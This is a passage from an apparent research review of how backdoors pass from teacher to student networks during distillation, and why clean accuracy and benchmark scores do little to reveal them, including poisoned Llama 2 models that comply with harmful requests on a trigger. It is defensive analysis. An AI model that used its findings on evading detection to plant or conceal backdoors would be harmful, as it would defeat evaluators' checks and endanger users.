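Here x is the teacher's input, v is the part of it that the student sees, and y is the label; ⪰ means the difference is at least as large in every direction. A student that learns from the teacher therefore converges faster, and the benefit grows with the noise in the labels. In an experiment with GPT-2 models, distillation reached a given loss in fewer steps than ordinary training and saved the most steps on text whose next word was hardest to predict.

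The theorem assumes that the teacher is the best possible model of its kind, that the student sees only some of the teacher's input features, and that the student learns only from the teacher. Under those assumptions, the student cannot outperform its teacher. The theorem explains why a student may do better than the same model trained briefly on true labels, but a student that outscores its teacher must do so for another reason.

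Regularisation is one candidate, and ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights, shows how it would work. Let d measure how much the training inputs vary in some direction, and let c be the size of the penalty. The teacher's fitted values keep a fraction

s = d ÷ (d + c)

of the pattern in the labels along that direction. A student that learns from those fitted values, with the same inputs and penalty, keeps s². Where s is 0.95, the student still keeps 90% of the pattern, but where s is 0.30, it keeps only 9%. This improves predictions if the weak directions contain mostly noise, and makes them worse if they contain useful information. Without a penalty, s is 1 and the student learns the same function as the teacher.

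In 2020, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett analysed self-distillation in a broader class of models and found that it amplifies regularisation. The ridge calculation relies on fixed features and squared error. A deep network learns its features during training and usually minimises cross-entropy, so the calculation is only a guide to what may happen in a deep network.

Lanzillotta and colleagues tested whether the teacher's particular probabilities matter or whether softening the labels is enough. They compared distillation with label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over the others. The table shows accuracy with true labels alone and the change in percentage points from each method, averaged over repeated runs.

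| Dataset and share of the teacher's data | True labels alone | Label smoothing | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 74.20% | −0.84 | +6.01 |
| CIFAR-10, 100% | 85.43% | +0.28 | +1.53 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 35.36% | +0.38 | +25.46 |
| CIFAR-100, 100% | 74.42% | +0.47 | +2.12 |

Label smoothing made little difference at any size, so the teacher's probabilities must contain useful information about the images. The gain from distillation is largest when the student has little data. When the student has as much data as the teacher, the gain is still one or two points, which is about how much many students outscore their backdoored teachers by.

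### Imperfect imitation

Stanton and others found in 2021 that students rarely reproduce their teachers exactly, and that students that agreed more with their teachers were not necessarily more accurate. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) describes conditions in which a student gets better at imitating its teacher without getting better at the task.

*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) measured how a student's performance correlates with its agreement with the teacher in language models. On six sets of mathematical problems, the rank correlation was negative, from −0.09 to −0.63, and statistically significant on two. On eight tests of common sence, it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21 and was never significant. Larger students agreed less with their teachers after distillation, so these correlations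 may partly reflect the students' size.

Lanzillotta and colleagues found the opposite in image classifiers, where students that gained more agreement with the teacher also gained more accuracy over networks trained on labels alone. But many of their students were trained on much less data than the teachers. When a teacher is far more accurate than the student could become by itself, agreeing with it usually means being right. Once the student is about as accurate as the teacher, it can outscore the teacher only by being right where they disagree.

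A student can avoid some of its teacher's mistakes if those mistakes are scattered. Suppose a teacher is right on 88% of images and its mistakes are independent, even among nearly identical images. A student that learned to give one answer for a group of five such images would follow the teacher's majority answer and be right about 98.6% of the time. If the teacher gets all five wrong together, the student learns the mistake. Real errors fall between these extremes, so the gain is much smaller.

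Ramesh and colleagues added random noise to the teacher's logits to see how much students could tolerate. A moderate amount lowered one student's score by 3.6%. Five times as much noise cut another student's accuracy from 55.87% to 5.85%. Overall, they found little relationship between how good a teacher was and how much its student improved, although a teacher that had not been fine-tuned for the task could reduce the student's performance by up to 40%. A modest loss of accuracy in a backdoored teacher may therefore have little effect on its student.

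Students of Wang and Zhao's most badly damaged teacher scored far lower when they copied its internal activations than when they learned from its soft labels. Here too, closer imitation may have passed on more of the teacher's damage.

Li and He (2026), in *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, give a theoretical reason to expect a trade-off. They study the generalisation gap, which is how much higher a model's loss is on new data than on its training data. Writing G_T for the teacher's expected gap and G_S for the student's, they prove two bounds:

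G_S ≤ G_T + σ√(2K)

G_S ≥ c × G_T − K ÷ η

K measures how far the student's training process diverges from the teacher's, and the other symbols are constants that describe how the teacher's gap varies. If K is small, the student's gap must be close to the teacher's or at least a fixed fraction of it. A much smaller gap is possible only if K is large. The bounds don't show that a student with a smaller gap is more accurate, since a model that does equally badly on old and new data has no gap.

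### A larger or better-suited student

A student may also beat its teacher because it is a network better suited to the task. Busbridge and colleagues trained language models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, including teachers smaller than their students. Some students reached a lower (better) cross-entropy on text than their teachers, which the researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation.

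They also found a capacity gap, meaning that beyond some point a better teacher produced a worse student. As the teacher got stronger, the student's predictions differed more from the teacher's. A small drop in a teacher's accuracy therefore does not have to lower its student's accuracy, although the teachers in that study were not chosen for having backdoors.

Most students in the attack papers are smaller than their teachers, so size cannot explain their higher scores. A smaller network can still suit a dataset better. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a clean vision transformer scored about 85% on CIFAR-10, while a MobileNet distilled from a clean ResNet-50 scored about 92%. MobileNet could therefore outscore that transformer with or without a backdoor.

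### With enough data, true labels do as well

The benefits of distillation shrink as the student gets more labelled data. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter language model on up to 939,000 examples of instructions and answers. Their teacher had 70 billion parameters and had learned from the same examples. With fewer than about 80,000 examples, distilled students scored up to 5 points higher than students trained directly on the answers. With the full set, the distilled student averaged 51.52 on five benchmarks and the directly trained one 51.57, both far below the teacher's 66.41.

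Lanzillotta and colleagues found that training on true labels worked better than distillation once the student had more data than its teacher or was a more powerful network. In their experiments with pre-trained teachers, distillation did better on the five smaller datasets, which had between about 1,000 and 8,000 training images. On the largest, with 75,750 photographs of food, the distilled student scored 75.09%, which was higher than its teacher's 70.76% but lower than the 81.84% scored by the student trained on labels.

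Busbridge and colleagues reach the same conclusion for language models. Given enough data or computation, distillation does not achieve a lower cross-entropy than ordinary training. It is more efficient only when the student's training budget is limited and the teacher already exists or will have other uses. This is consistent with the theorem by Xie and colleagues for simpler models, where the two methods reach the same final weights and differ only in speed.

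An exception is a teacher that has learned things the student's data doesn't contain. When Liu and colleagues switched to a teacher with much broader training, the student gained about 4 points even on the full dataset.

A student can still outscore a weak teacher, since the same network trained on labels alone might outscore that teacher too. But the evidence above suggests that a user with plenty of labelled data could often train without a downloaded teacher, and so avoid any backdoor in it, without losing accuracy.

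### Do students learn only the clean knowledge?

Cheng and colleagues attribute their students' high scores to the students learning only the teacher's clean knowledge. On this account, the backdoor lowers the teacher's score, and the student scores higher because it did not learn the backdoor. If that were the whole explanation, students should not outscore clean teachers, or backdoored teachers whose backdoor they have also learned.

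Some control students outscore their clean teachers, which contradicts the first prediction. A student can therefore outscore its teacher without any damage from a backdoor, though such damage can widen the lead.

The second prediction fails in Cheng and colleagues' results. The attack success rates of the 15 students that beat their teachers range from 60% to 99% and average 79%. The other 30 average 85%, but the two groups differ in their tasks, so the gap is not clear support for the explanation. These rates are also an imperfect measure of whether the backdoor transferred, because the researchers found that their triggers still worked on students of a clean teacher.

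Wang and Zhao's results avoid that problem. Their trigger produced the target answer only 3.73% of the time in the control MobileNet student and 97.50% of the time in the student of the backdoored teacher. The backdoored teacher's student had clearly learned the backdoor, and it still outscored its teacher.

A better explanation is that data without triggers never elicit the planted answers. If a teacher behaves like a clean model on ordinary inputs, its student gets nearly the same soft labels as a control student would. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) similarly explains that earlier backdoors in language models mostly failed to reach students because their triggers were rare in the data used for distillation.

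*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* supports this version. The table shows how much clean accuracy ResNet50 teachers lost to six backdoors, and how their ResNet18 students compared with a control student that scored 70.5%. A negative loss means the student outscored the control.

| Backdoor | Teacher's loss (points) | Student's loss (points) | Student's attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.28 | −0.47 | 0.11% |
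| WaNet | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.09% |
| Blend | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.10% |
| Refool | 1.09 | 0.05 | 0.80% |
| Natural trigger, frequency | 2.12 | 0.42 | 96.65% |
| Natural trigger, spatial | 3.62 | 1.98 | 96.23% |

The four backdoors with artificial triggers disappeared during distillation, and those students scored about as high as the control. The natural triggers occur in ordinary images, so the student was trained on the planted answers during distillation. It learned the backdoor and lost accuracy. In a second pair of networks, the natural triggers lowered the students' accuracy by 2.46 and 1.28 points, nearly as much as they lowered the teachers' (2.54 and 1.59).

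The paper also used only 50 ImageNet classes to distill the teachers with natural triggers. When these classes included the attacker's target class, the students learned the backdoor and scored 85.64% and 87.56%. When the classes excluded it, the students' attack success rate was zero and they scored 88.60% and 88.36%, close to the control's 88.72%. The change of classes may explain part of the difference, but the results fit the idea that a student keeps its accuracy when its data don't expose the backdoor.

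Even so, none of the students in the table beat its teacher. The control student was more than 6 points below the clean ResNet50, so avoiding a loss of a point or two could not close that gap. A student that learned only clean knowledge would match a control student, but whether it would also beat its teacher depends on the two networks and their data.

The explanation also omits how the student avoids the teacher's mistakes. A teacher loses clean accuracy when it answers inputs without triggers incorrectly, and a student that copied it perfectly on those inputs would make the same mistakes. To score higher, the student needs something that corrects them, such as true labels, new data or a tendency not to reproduce scattered errors.

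### An experiment to separate the causes

Published comparisons usually change several of these things at once. Cheng and colleagues varied the balance between the teacher's outputs and the true labels, but only with backdoored teachers, so their results can't show whether the balance matters more when the teacher has a backdoor.

A better experiment would split the training data in half and use one half to train five clean and five backdoored teachers, each with a different random seed. Researchers would distil every teacher into four students, training two on the teacher's half of the data and two on the other half, with and without the true-label term in each case. They would also train the student network on true labels alone, once on each half. Every student would train for the same number of steps, even if it caught up with its teacher sooner.

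| Possible cause of the lead | Expected result |
|---|---|
| True labels | A smaller lead without the true-label term, over clean and backdoored teachers alike |
| New data | A smaller lead when the student uses the teacher's own half |
| Soft labels | A distilled student that beats the same network trained on labels alone |
| A better-suited network | A network trained on labels alone that already beats the clean teachers |
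| Damage to the teacher | A larger lead over backdoored teachers, although both groups of students score about the same |
| Leaving the backdoor behind | No lead over clean teachers, and a lead over backdoored ones only when the backdoor fails to transfer |

Testing the true-label term requires the other half of the data, because a teacher has probably memorised most of the labels in its own half and would pass them on to the student even without that term. To test the last row, the researchers would need one backdoor that survives distillation and one that doesn't.

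Five seeds per condition would be enough to detect fairly small effects. If the students' accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between the accuracy gained from true labels with a clean teacher and the accuracy gained with a backdoored one. With one seed per condition, the difference would have to be more than a full point to have the same chance of being detected.

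## What equal clean accuracy leaves undetermined

A student's clean accuracy does not show whether it has inherited its teacher's backdoor. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* compares two ResNet18 students that learned from ResNet50 teachers with different backdoors, using the same ordinary ImageNet pictures. The student of the BadNets teacher scored 70.97% on clean images, and the trigger worked on it 0.11% of the time. The other teacher's trigger was a natural one, a pattern in the coarse structure of the whole image. Its student scored 70.08%, and the trigger worked 96.65% of the time. The control student scored 70.5%, about halfway between the two.

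The 0.89-point gap amounts to 445 of 50,000 images, probably too many for sampling error alone. Other students in the paper came much closer to their controls in accuracy.

| Student network | Teacher's backdoor | Student's clean accuracy | Control student | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | BadNets | 70.97% | 70.50% | 0.11% |
| ResNet18 | Natural trigger, frequency | 70.08% | 70.50% | 96.65% |
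| Half-width ResNet18 | BadNets | 61.95% | 61.89% | 0.12% |
| Half-width ResNet18, less weight on the teacher | Natural trigger, frequency | 61.76% | 61.89% | 94.82% |
| EfficientNetV2-B0 | Natural trigger, frequency | 76.73% | 76.69% | 84.64% |
| DeiT-Tiny | Natural trigger, frequency | 74.16% | 74.18% | 96.19% |

The EfficientNet student, which has a working backdoor, classified about 20 more images correctly than its control. The DeiT student classified about 10 fewer correctly than its own control. Both differences are far smaller than the sampling error, which is about 0.2 points on a test set of this size.

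The spatial backdoor, whose trigger is a small region of the picture, lowered clean accuracy more, by about two points in both the EfficientNet and DeiT students. In half-width ResNet18 students of the spatial teacher, attack success rose from 52.51% to 94.83% as the researchers increased the weight on the teacher's outputs, and clean accuracy fell from 60.90% to 59.43%. Clean accuracy can therefore give some indication of how well a student has learned a known backdoor, but a user who doesn't know which backdoor to expect can't use the score that way.

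### What the distillation images expose

A student learns only from its teacher's outputs on the images used for distillation. About 3% of those images contained the natural pattern, and none contained the BadNets patch.

The researchers looked for the same difference inside the teachers. In each teacher, they identified the eight channels that contributed most to the target answer on triggered images, then ranked those channels by their contribution on 20,000 ordinary images. The channels ranked between the 1st and 22nd percentiles with artificial triggers, but at the 52nd and 56th with natural triggers, which means the natural triggers relied on channels that already contributed on ordinary images. The contrast is weaker when only the top four channels are counted, with the frequency teacher's channels at the 28th percentile and the Blend teacher's at the 21st.

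A student can also have low clean accuracy and still carry a working backdoor. When the researchers distilled the natural-trigger teachers on synthetic computer-graphics images, the students classified only about 15% of ordinary test images correctly, yet the triggers worked 94.76% and 100% of the time.

A teacher can also pass security checks and still produce a student with a backdoor, so Chen and colleagues advise developers to always test the distilled student, even if they consider the teacher secure. Measuring the student's clean accuracy would not be enough, because all four students in the table with a working backdoor scored within half a point of their controls.

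### How far a pass should move a suspicion

Suppose that one downloadable model in a hundred has a backdoor, and that 98% of clean models and 95% of backdoored ones pass a user's accuracy check. These rates are made up, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. Out of 100,000 models:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 97,020 | 1,980 | 99,000 |
| Backdoored | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

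Of the 97,970 models that pass, 950 have a backdoor, or 0.97%. The user began with a suspicion of 1% and has hardly moved. In terms of odds,

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of backdoored models that pass ÷ share of clean models that pass)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, here 0.95 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.97. If the ratio were 1, a pass would not change the user's suspicion at all. The ratio doesn't depend on what the user believed beforehand, so someone who started with a suspicion of 50% would end at 49.2%. A pass would lower a suspicion of 1% to 0.1% only if backdoored models passed about a tenth as often as clean ones.

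Repeating the clean-accuracy check on fresh images doesn't help much. Multiplying the ratios from each check would be valid only if the results were independent for a given kind of model, and they are not. A backdoored model that does well on one sample of ordinary images will nearly always do well on the next, for the same reason.

A ratio of exactly 1 has occurred in practice. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* (2020) contains 1,000 networks for developing backdoor detectors. All of them classify artificial traffic signs with more than 99% accuracy, and half are meant to have a backdoor. Every model passes any accuracy threshold up to 99%, so passing doesn't change the probability that a randomly chosen model has a backdoor. The collection doesn't show how often backdoored models reach 99% in general, because high accuracy was a condition for including them.

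NIST later found that a software bug had left four of the supposedly poisoned networks without a trigger. Testing them on triggered images could have revealed the mistake, but measuring their clean accuracy could not, since the clean networks in the collection also score above 99%.

### Why a failure is weak evidence too

In the example, 2,030 models fail and 50 of those have a backdoor, so a failure raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 2.5%. A pass changes the probability less. But more than 97% of the models the user rejects are clean, and 950 of the 1,000 backdoored models pass.

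Models without backdoors can perform poorly for reasons such as too little training data or poor training. This complicated TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme run by a research agency of the US intelligence community. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that a network that keeps misclassifying one category may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained. Some networks also learn shortcuts that nobody planted, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds.

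False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Many were ordinary misclassifications, and the teams that built detectors had to add filters to remove them. The evaluators made the test models as accurate as they could, so that a detector could not succeed just by noticing bad classifiers. Their collection contained 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. They left out another 28,235 that either missed the accuracy requirement or were surplus.

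Low accuracy can even be a sign that a model is clean. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), the attacker's models were about as accurate as clean models from a similarly well-equipped developer, and clearly more accurate than the clean models a consumer could train on their own small dataset. An accuracy threshold between those two levels would reject the consumer's clean models and accept the attacker's backdoored ones.

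Suppose that only 90% of clean models pass, while 95% of backdoored ones still do. A pass now raises the probability that a model is backdoored from 1% to 1.05%, and a failure lowers it from 1% to about 0.5%. These pass rates may be realistic for a public repository, because an attacker has good reason to measure clean accuracy before uploading and to retrain a model that scores badly, while an honest amateur may upload such a model anyway.

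Failing a clean-accuracy check is more informative when the model can be compared with a clean baseline trained in the same way. In the benchmark by Tajalli and colleagues, 13 of the 76 backdoored networks scored more than one point below their clean baselines. If only 1% of retrained clean networks fell that far, such a drop would raise the estimated probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 15%. But seven of the 13 came from WaNet, whose training settings may have caused the loss. Such a drop therefore mainly shows that someone trained the model differently, which may or may not mean that they added a backdoor.

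### Traces in the input, the features and the parameters

Nobody can observe stealth directly, but researchers can measure the traces a backdoor leaves, which Tajalli and colleagues call footprints and look for in three places:

- In the input, they measure how much the trigger changes the image, pixel by pixel or as a viewer might perceive it.
- In the internal features, they measure whether the network represents triggered images separately from ordinary ones, usually in its second-to-last layer.
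- In the parameters, they measure whether the backdoor is concentrated in a few channels that are unusually sensitive or influential.

If all the measures estimated a single property called stealth, they would rank backdoors in roughly the same order. The researchers tested this with rank correlations, which equal 1 when two measures give the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when the orders are reversed. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of measures.

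| | Input | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.69 | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| Features | | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Parameters | | | 0.50 |

Measures of the same kind, whether input, feature or parameter, agree moderately well. Some of the agreement among input measures is automatic, because two of the pixel measures express the same quantity in different ways. Measures of different kinds mostly don't agree, and backdoors with fainter triggers tend to leave slightly larger traces in the parameters. Feature and parameter measures agree somewhat, but this is partly because some backdoors failed, and a network that never learned the trigger has little trace of it in its features or parameters. The 76 networks also come from only ten attacks, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 76 independent networks.

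The next table gives the average size of each attack's traces as a percentile, where 0 is the smallest in the benchmark and 1 the largest. The last column shows the average change in clean accuracy from the clean baseline, calculated from the benchmark's scores on all four datasets.

| Attack | Input | Features | Parameters | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.0 |
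| Blend | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 | −0.1 |
| WaNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 | −3.4 |
| BppAttack | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.0 |
| Adap-Patch | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 | −0.8 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| Narcissus | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 | −0.1 |
| Grond | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 | +0.1 |
| DFST | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 | +0.3 |
| DFBA | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 | −1.3 |

BppAttack leaves the smallest traces in the input, Adap-Patch in the features and Grond in the parameters. The same three rank lowest when the researchers exclude networks with attack success below 60%. No attack leaves small traces in all three places, and neither does any of the five families into which the paper groups the attacks. Grond comes closest, but it is at the 42nd percentile for input traces. The percentiles only compare these attacks with one another, so a low one doesn't mean an inspector would miss the backdoor.

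Clean accuracy doesn't predict how large a trace an attack leaves in the input, the features or the parameters. The rank correlation between an attack's average accuracy loss and the size of its traces is −0.25 for the input, −0.14 for the features and 0.32 for the parameters. With ten attacks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.65 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. DFST's networks, for example, were on average slightly more accurate than the clean ones, yet DFST left the second-largest traces in both the input and the features.

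A person who downloads a model mostly can't measure the traces a backdoor leaves, because nearly all of the measures require the trigger or the poisoned training examples. The exception is an upper bound on how strongly each channel can amplify a change in its input, which anyone can calculate from the weights, but it is one of the least stable measures. When the researchers retrained four attacks with five random seeds each, the attacks' ranking on this measure changed so much that the average correlation between seeds was −0.07. In 19 of the 76 backdoored networks, the bound was lower than in the corresponding clean network.

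### Necessary but not sufficient

A model that nobody can tell from a clean one must match the clean one's accuracy, because measuring accuracy is itself a way of telling them apart. Suppose that clean training gives accuracy A_c, and that training with the backdoor gives accuracy lower by δ. An inspector who knows both figures tests a model on n random examples and declares it backdoored if it scores below the midpoint. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most

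exp(−n × δ² ÷ 2)

For a loss of one point and 100,000 examples, this is 0.7%. A smaller loss takes more examples to detect, but enough examples will reveal a loss of any fixed size. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) therefore treat matching accuracy as the minimum requirement for undetectability in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*.

Equal clean accuracy doesn't show that two models behave the same on every input. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications, then checks it on held-out data. Suppose the classifier misbehaves on one application in a million. A test set of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing such a case, and if it did, the extra mistake would look like any other. The bank would measure the accuracy correctly without learning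 how the classifier treats the applications that matter to an attacker.

The ideal backdoored classifier described earlier is another counterexample. It behaves like a clean model on every input without the trigger, so its clean accuracy is identical. But anyone who tried the trigger would notice the difference at once, and someone who examined how the model was built could find the part that detects the trigger.

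A large enough loss of clean accuracy can therefore refute a claim that a backdoored model is indistinguishable from a clean one, but the absence of a loss can't establish it. Goldwasser and colleagues, and Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no efficient test will find. Clean accuracy is still a useful check here. In experiments on standard image networks, the models of Choudhary and colleagues scored 1.5 to 8.5 points below their baselines, and an inspector who had the original network and a large test set could notice losses of that size. This doesn't contradict their proof, because its hardness assumption concerns what happens as a network's layers grow.

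### What the measure is still good for

Clean accuracy is easy to measure because a user needs only labelled examples of the ordinary task and the ability to run the model. She would probably measure it anyway to find out whether the model is useful.

The check works well against cruder tampering. Suppose that 1% of models come from attackers who flipped training labels, and that 5% of those models pass, compared with 98% of clean models. A pass then lowers the probability of that kind of sabotage from 1% to about 0.05%, while barely changing the probability of a backdoor.

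Clean accuracy is most informative after a defence, because the score before the repair serves as the baseline that users otherwise lack. TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (S_before − S_after) ÷ S_before × (A_after ÷ A_before)

S is the attack success rate and A is clean accuracy. A repair that removes the backdoor completely without lowering clean accuracy scores 1. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* reports results for five repair methods on its BadNets teacher, which started with 76.46% clean accuracy and 99.11% attack success. The fidelity scores below are calculated from those figures.

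| Repair | Clean accuracy after | Attack success after | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 52.5% | 0.7% | 0.68 |
| Fine-pruning | 70.2% | 0.0% | 0.92 |
| CLP | 74.2% | 0.0% | 0.97 |
| SAU | 64.1% | 99.5% | 0.00 |
| OTBR | 60.5% | 99.3% | 0.00 |

Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and CLP all remove the backdoor almost completely and differ only in clean accuracy, by up to 22 points. SAU and OTBR lower clean accuracy by 12 and 16 points but leave the backdoor intact, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show that a repair has worked. The exact losses may be unreliable. After CLP, the teacher with the spatial trigger scored 78.4%, higher than the clean ResNet50's 76.74%, and the researchers may have tested the repaired models on different images.

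Fidelity also gives equal weight to lost accuracy and remaining attack success. A repair that keeps all of a model's accuracy but leaves 3% of the attack success scores the same as one that removes the backdoor entirely but loses 3% of the accuracy. That may be reasonable for a film-review classifier, but most people would give up the accuracy to remove a backdoor from a network that recognizes stop signs.

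Reese and colleagues point out that repairing a model always lowers its clean accuracy, and that if the model had no backdoor, the user gets nothing in return. If each model she downloads has a 1% chance of being backdoored, a user who repairs them all makes 99 clean models worse for each backdoored one she treats. Passing the accuracy check lowers that chance only to 0.97%, so it barely helps her decide which models to repair.

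## What takes the place of clean accuracy in language models

A classifier's answer either matches the label or it doesn't. People ask chatbots to summarise contracts, fix programs and explain test results, and most of these requests have many acceptable answers and no label. Even when an evaluator can mark the answers, the score depends on the task, and there is no agreed way to combine the scores from thousands of tasks into one figure.

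Clean accuracy in the ordinary sense can therefore be measured only on narrow tasks. Cheng and colleagues could report it because their language models sorted texts into fixed classes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a clean accuracy of about 0.88 for small models that answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?", but this does not measure how well the same models write or reason.

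For models with broader uses, researchers report one or more of these measures:

| Measure | What it is | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Share of correct answers on a standard test, such as MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), ARC (school science) or TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | Any behaviour that the test questions don't call for |
| Graded replies | Marks that another language model gives to replies to set questions, as in MT-Bench | Rare faults, since the set is small |
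| Loss or perplexity | How well the model predicts ordinary text | Rare faults, since it is an average |
| False trigger rate | How often the planted behaviour appears when no trigger is present | Any other damage to the model |

Perplexity is a way of expressing the loss:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. If a backdoor misfires on 0.1% of ordinary texts and raises the average loss on those texts by 5, the overall loss rises by 0.005, which increases a perplexity of 10 to 10.05.

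### "Clean accuracy" with another meaning

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that makes them write gibberish when the prompt contains a trigger. They measured the perplexity of the text the models generated with and without the trigger. With 250 or more poisoned documents in the training data, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, while text generated without it stayed coherent. Both measurements come from the same backdoored model, so they can't show whether the backdoor made ordinary text slightly worse. A large decline is unlikely, since 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the biggest model's training tokens.

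In other experiments, the planted behaviour was a switch from English to German. The paper defines clean accuracy there as the share of outputs that stay in English when no trigger is present, which equals 100% minus the false trigger rate. This doesn't measure whether the answers are correct, so a model that answered every question with nonsense in English would score 100%.

One result from Souly and colleagues shows how far this measure can differ from a benchmark score. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, to make it comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Its clean accuracy, here the share of harmful requests without the trigger that it refused, was 100%. The table compares its results on four other tests of 100 questions each with those of the original model and a model fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples.

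| Test | Original model | Clean fine-tune | Poisoned fine-tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge, correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physics), correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
| XSTest (harmless questions that look harmful), refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

The poisoned model scored 20 points lower on ARC-Easy than the original model, but 25 points higher than the clean fine-tune, which is the proper baseline. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop in both fine-tuned models to training on free-form answers, which often left them failing to reply with a single letter. They suggest that the poisoned model lost less because its training data were more varied.

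### Six backdoored teachers and their students

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, ICLR 2026) starts with six Llama 2 models that other researchers had backdoored. Five come from the BackdoorLLM benchmark, and the makers of the sixth, RLHF-p, had uploaded it to Hugging Face. When a prompt contains the trigger, each model is meant to answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

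De Muri and colleagues distilled each of these teachers into a clean Llama 2 Chat model with 7 billion parameters. They trained each student to match its teacher's output probabilities, using the instructions in Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 everyday requests. Then they gave teachers and students 300 harmful prompts, 30 in each of ten categories, with and without the trigger. Another language model scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The rates below are percentages averaged over three runs, and the benchmark scores are for the teachers.

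| Backdoor | Teacher, no trigger | Teacher, trigger | Student, no trigger | Student, trigger | MMLU | ARC | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.7 | 23.3 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| MTBA | 5.0 | 10.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| CTBA | 5.3 | 36.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Sleeper | 4.7 | 21.0 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| VPI | 3.3 | 19.3 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
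| RLHF-p | 12.7 | 93.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| None (base model) | about 1 | – | – | – | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.47 |

None of the six backdoors transferred to a useful degree. The trigger raised a student's rate of harmful replies by three points at most, and in two students it lowered the rate. The triggers were too rare in the distillation data for the backdoors to transfer, since the trigger words appear in at most about 1% of the Alpaca instructions.

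The RLHF-p teacher is the least stealthy of the six. With no trigger present, it gave harmful replies to about 38 of the 300 prompts, compared with about three for the base model. Anyone who tried a few dozen harmful requests would probably have noticed.

RLHF-p's MMLU score is eight points below the base model's. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so sampling error can't account for a gap of that size, and a user who looked up the original Llama 2's score would see that something had changed. But its ARC score was two points higher, and its two-point fall on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, is within sampling error. Nor would the MMLU gap have shown that the model had a backdoor. Honest fine-tuning can lower scores by far more than eight points, as the clean fine-tune of Llama 3.1 shows. RLHF-p was also trained separately from the other five, and that training could have lowered MMLU with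 or without a backdoor.

This teacher's student makes the MMLU score look even less useful as a warning, because the student inherited the low score without the backdoor. It started as a clean Llama 2 Chat model and ended with the teacher's MMLU score of 0.38, but it gave harmful replies to only 1.3% of prompts without the trigger and 2.0% with it.

The other five teachers scored within a point of the base model on MMLU and TruthfulQA, although their false trigger rates were about three to five times as high. Benchmarks like these contain no harmful requests, so a model's willingness to answer such requests can't directly affect its score. Evaluators also often score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers. The model then writes nothing, so even one that refused every question in conversation could score highly.

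### How much 300 prompts can rule out

Suppose an evaluator sends 300 harmful prompts without a trigger and gets no harmful replies. If the true rate is p, and the prompts are a random sample, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate up to about 1%. After n prompts with no failures, this upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n.

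| True false trigger rate | Chance that 300 prompts reveal it at least once | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

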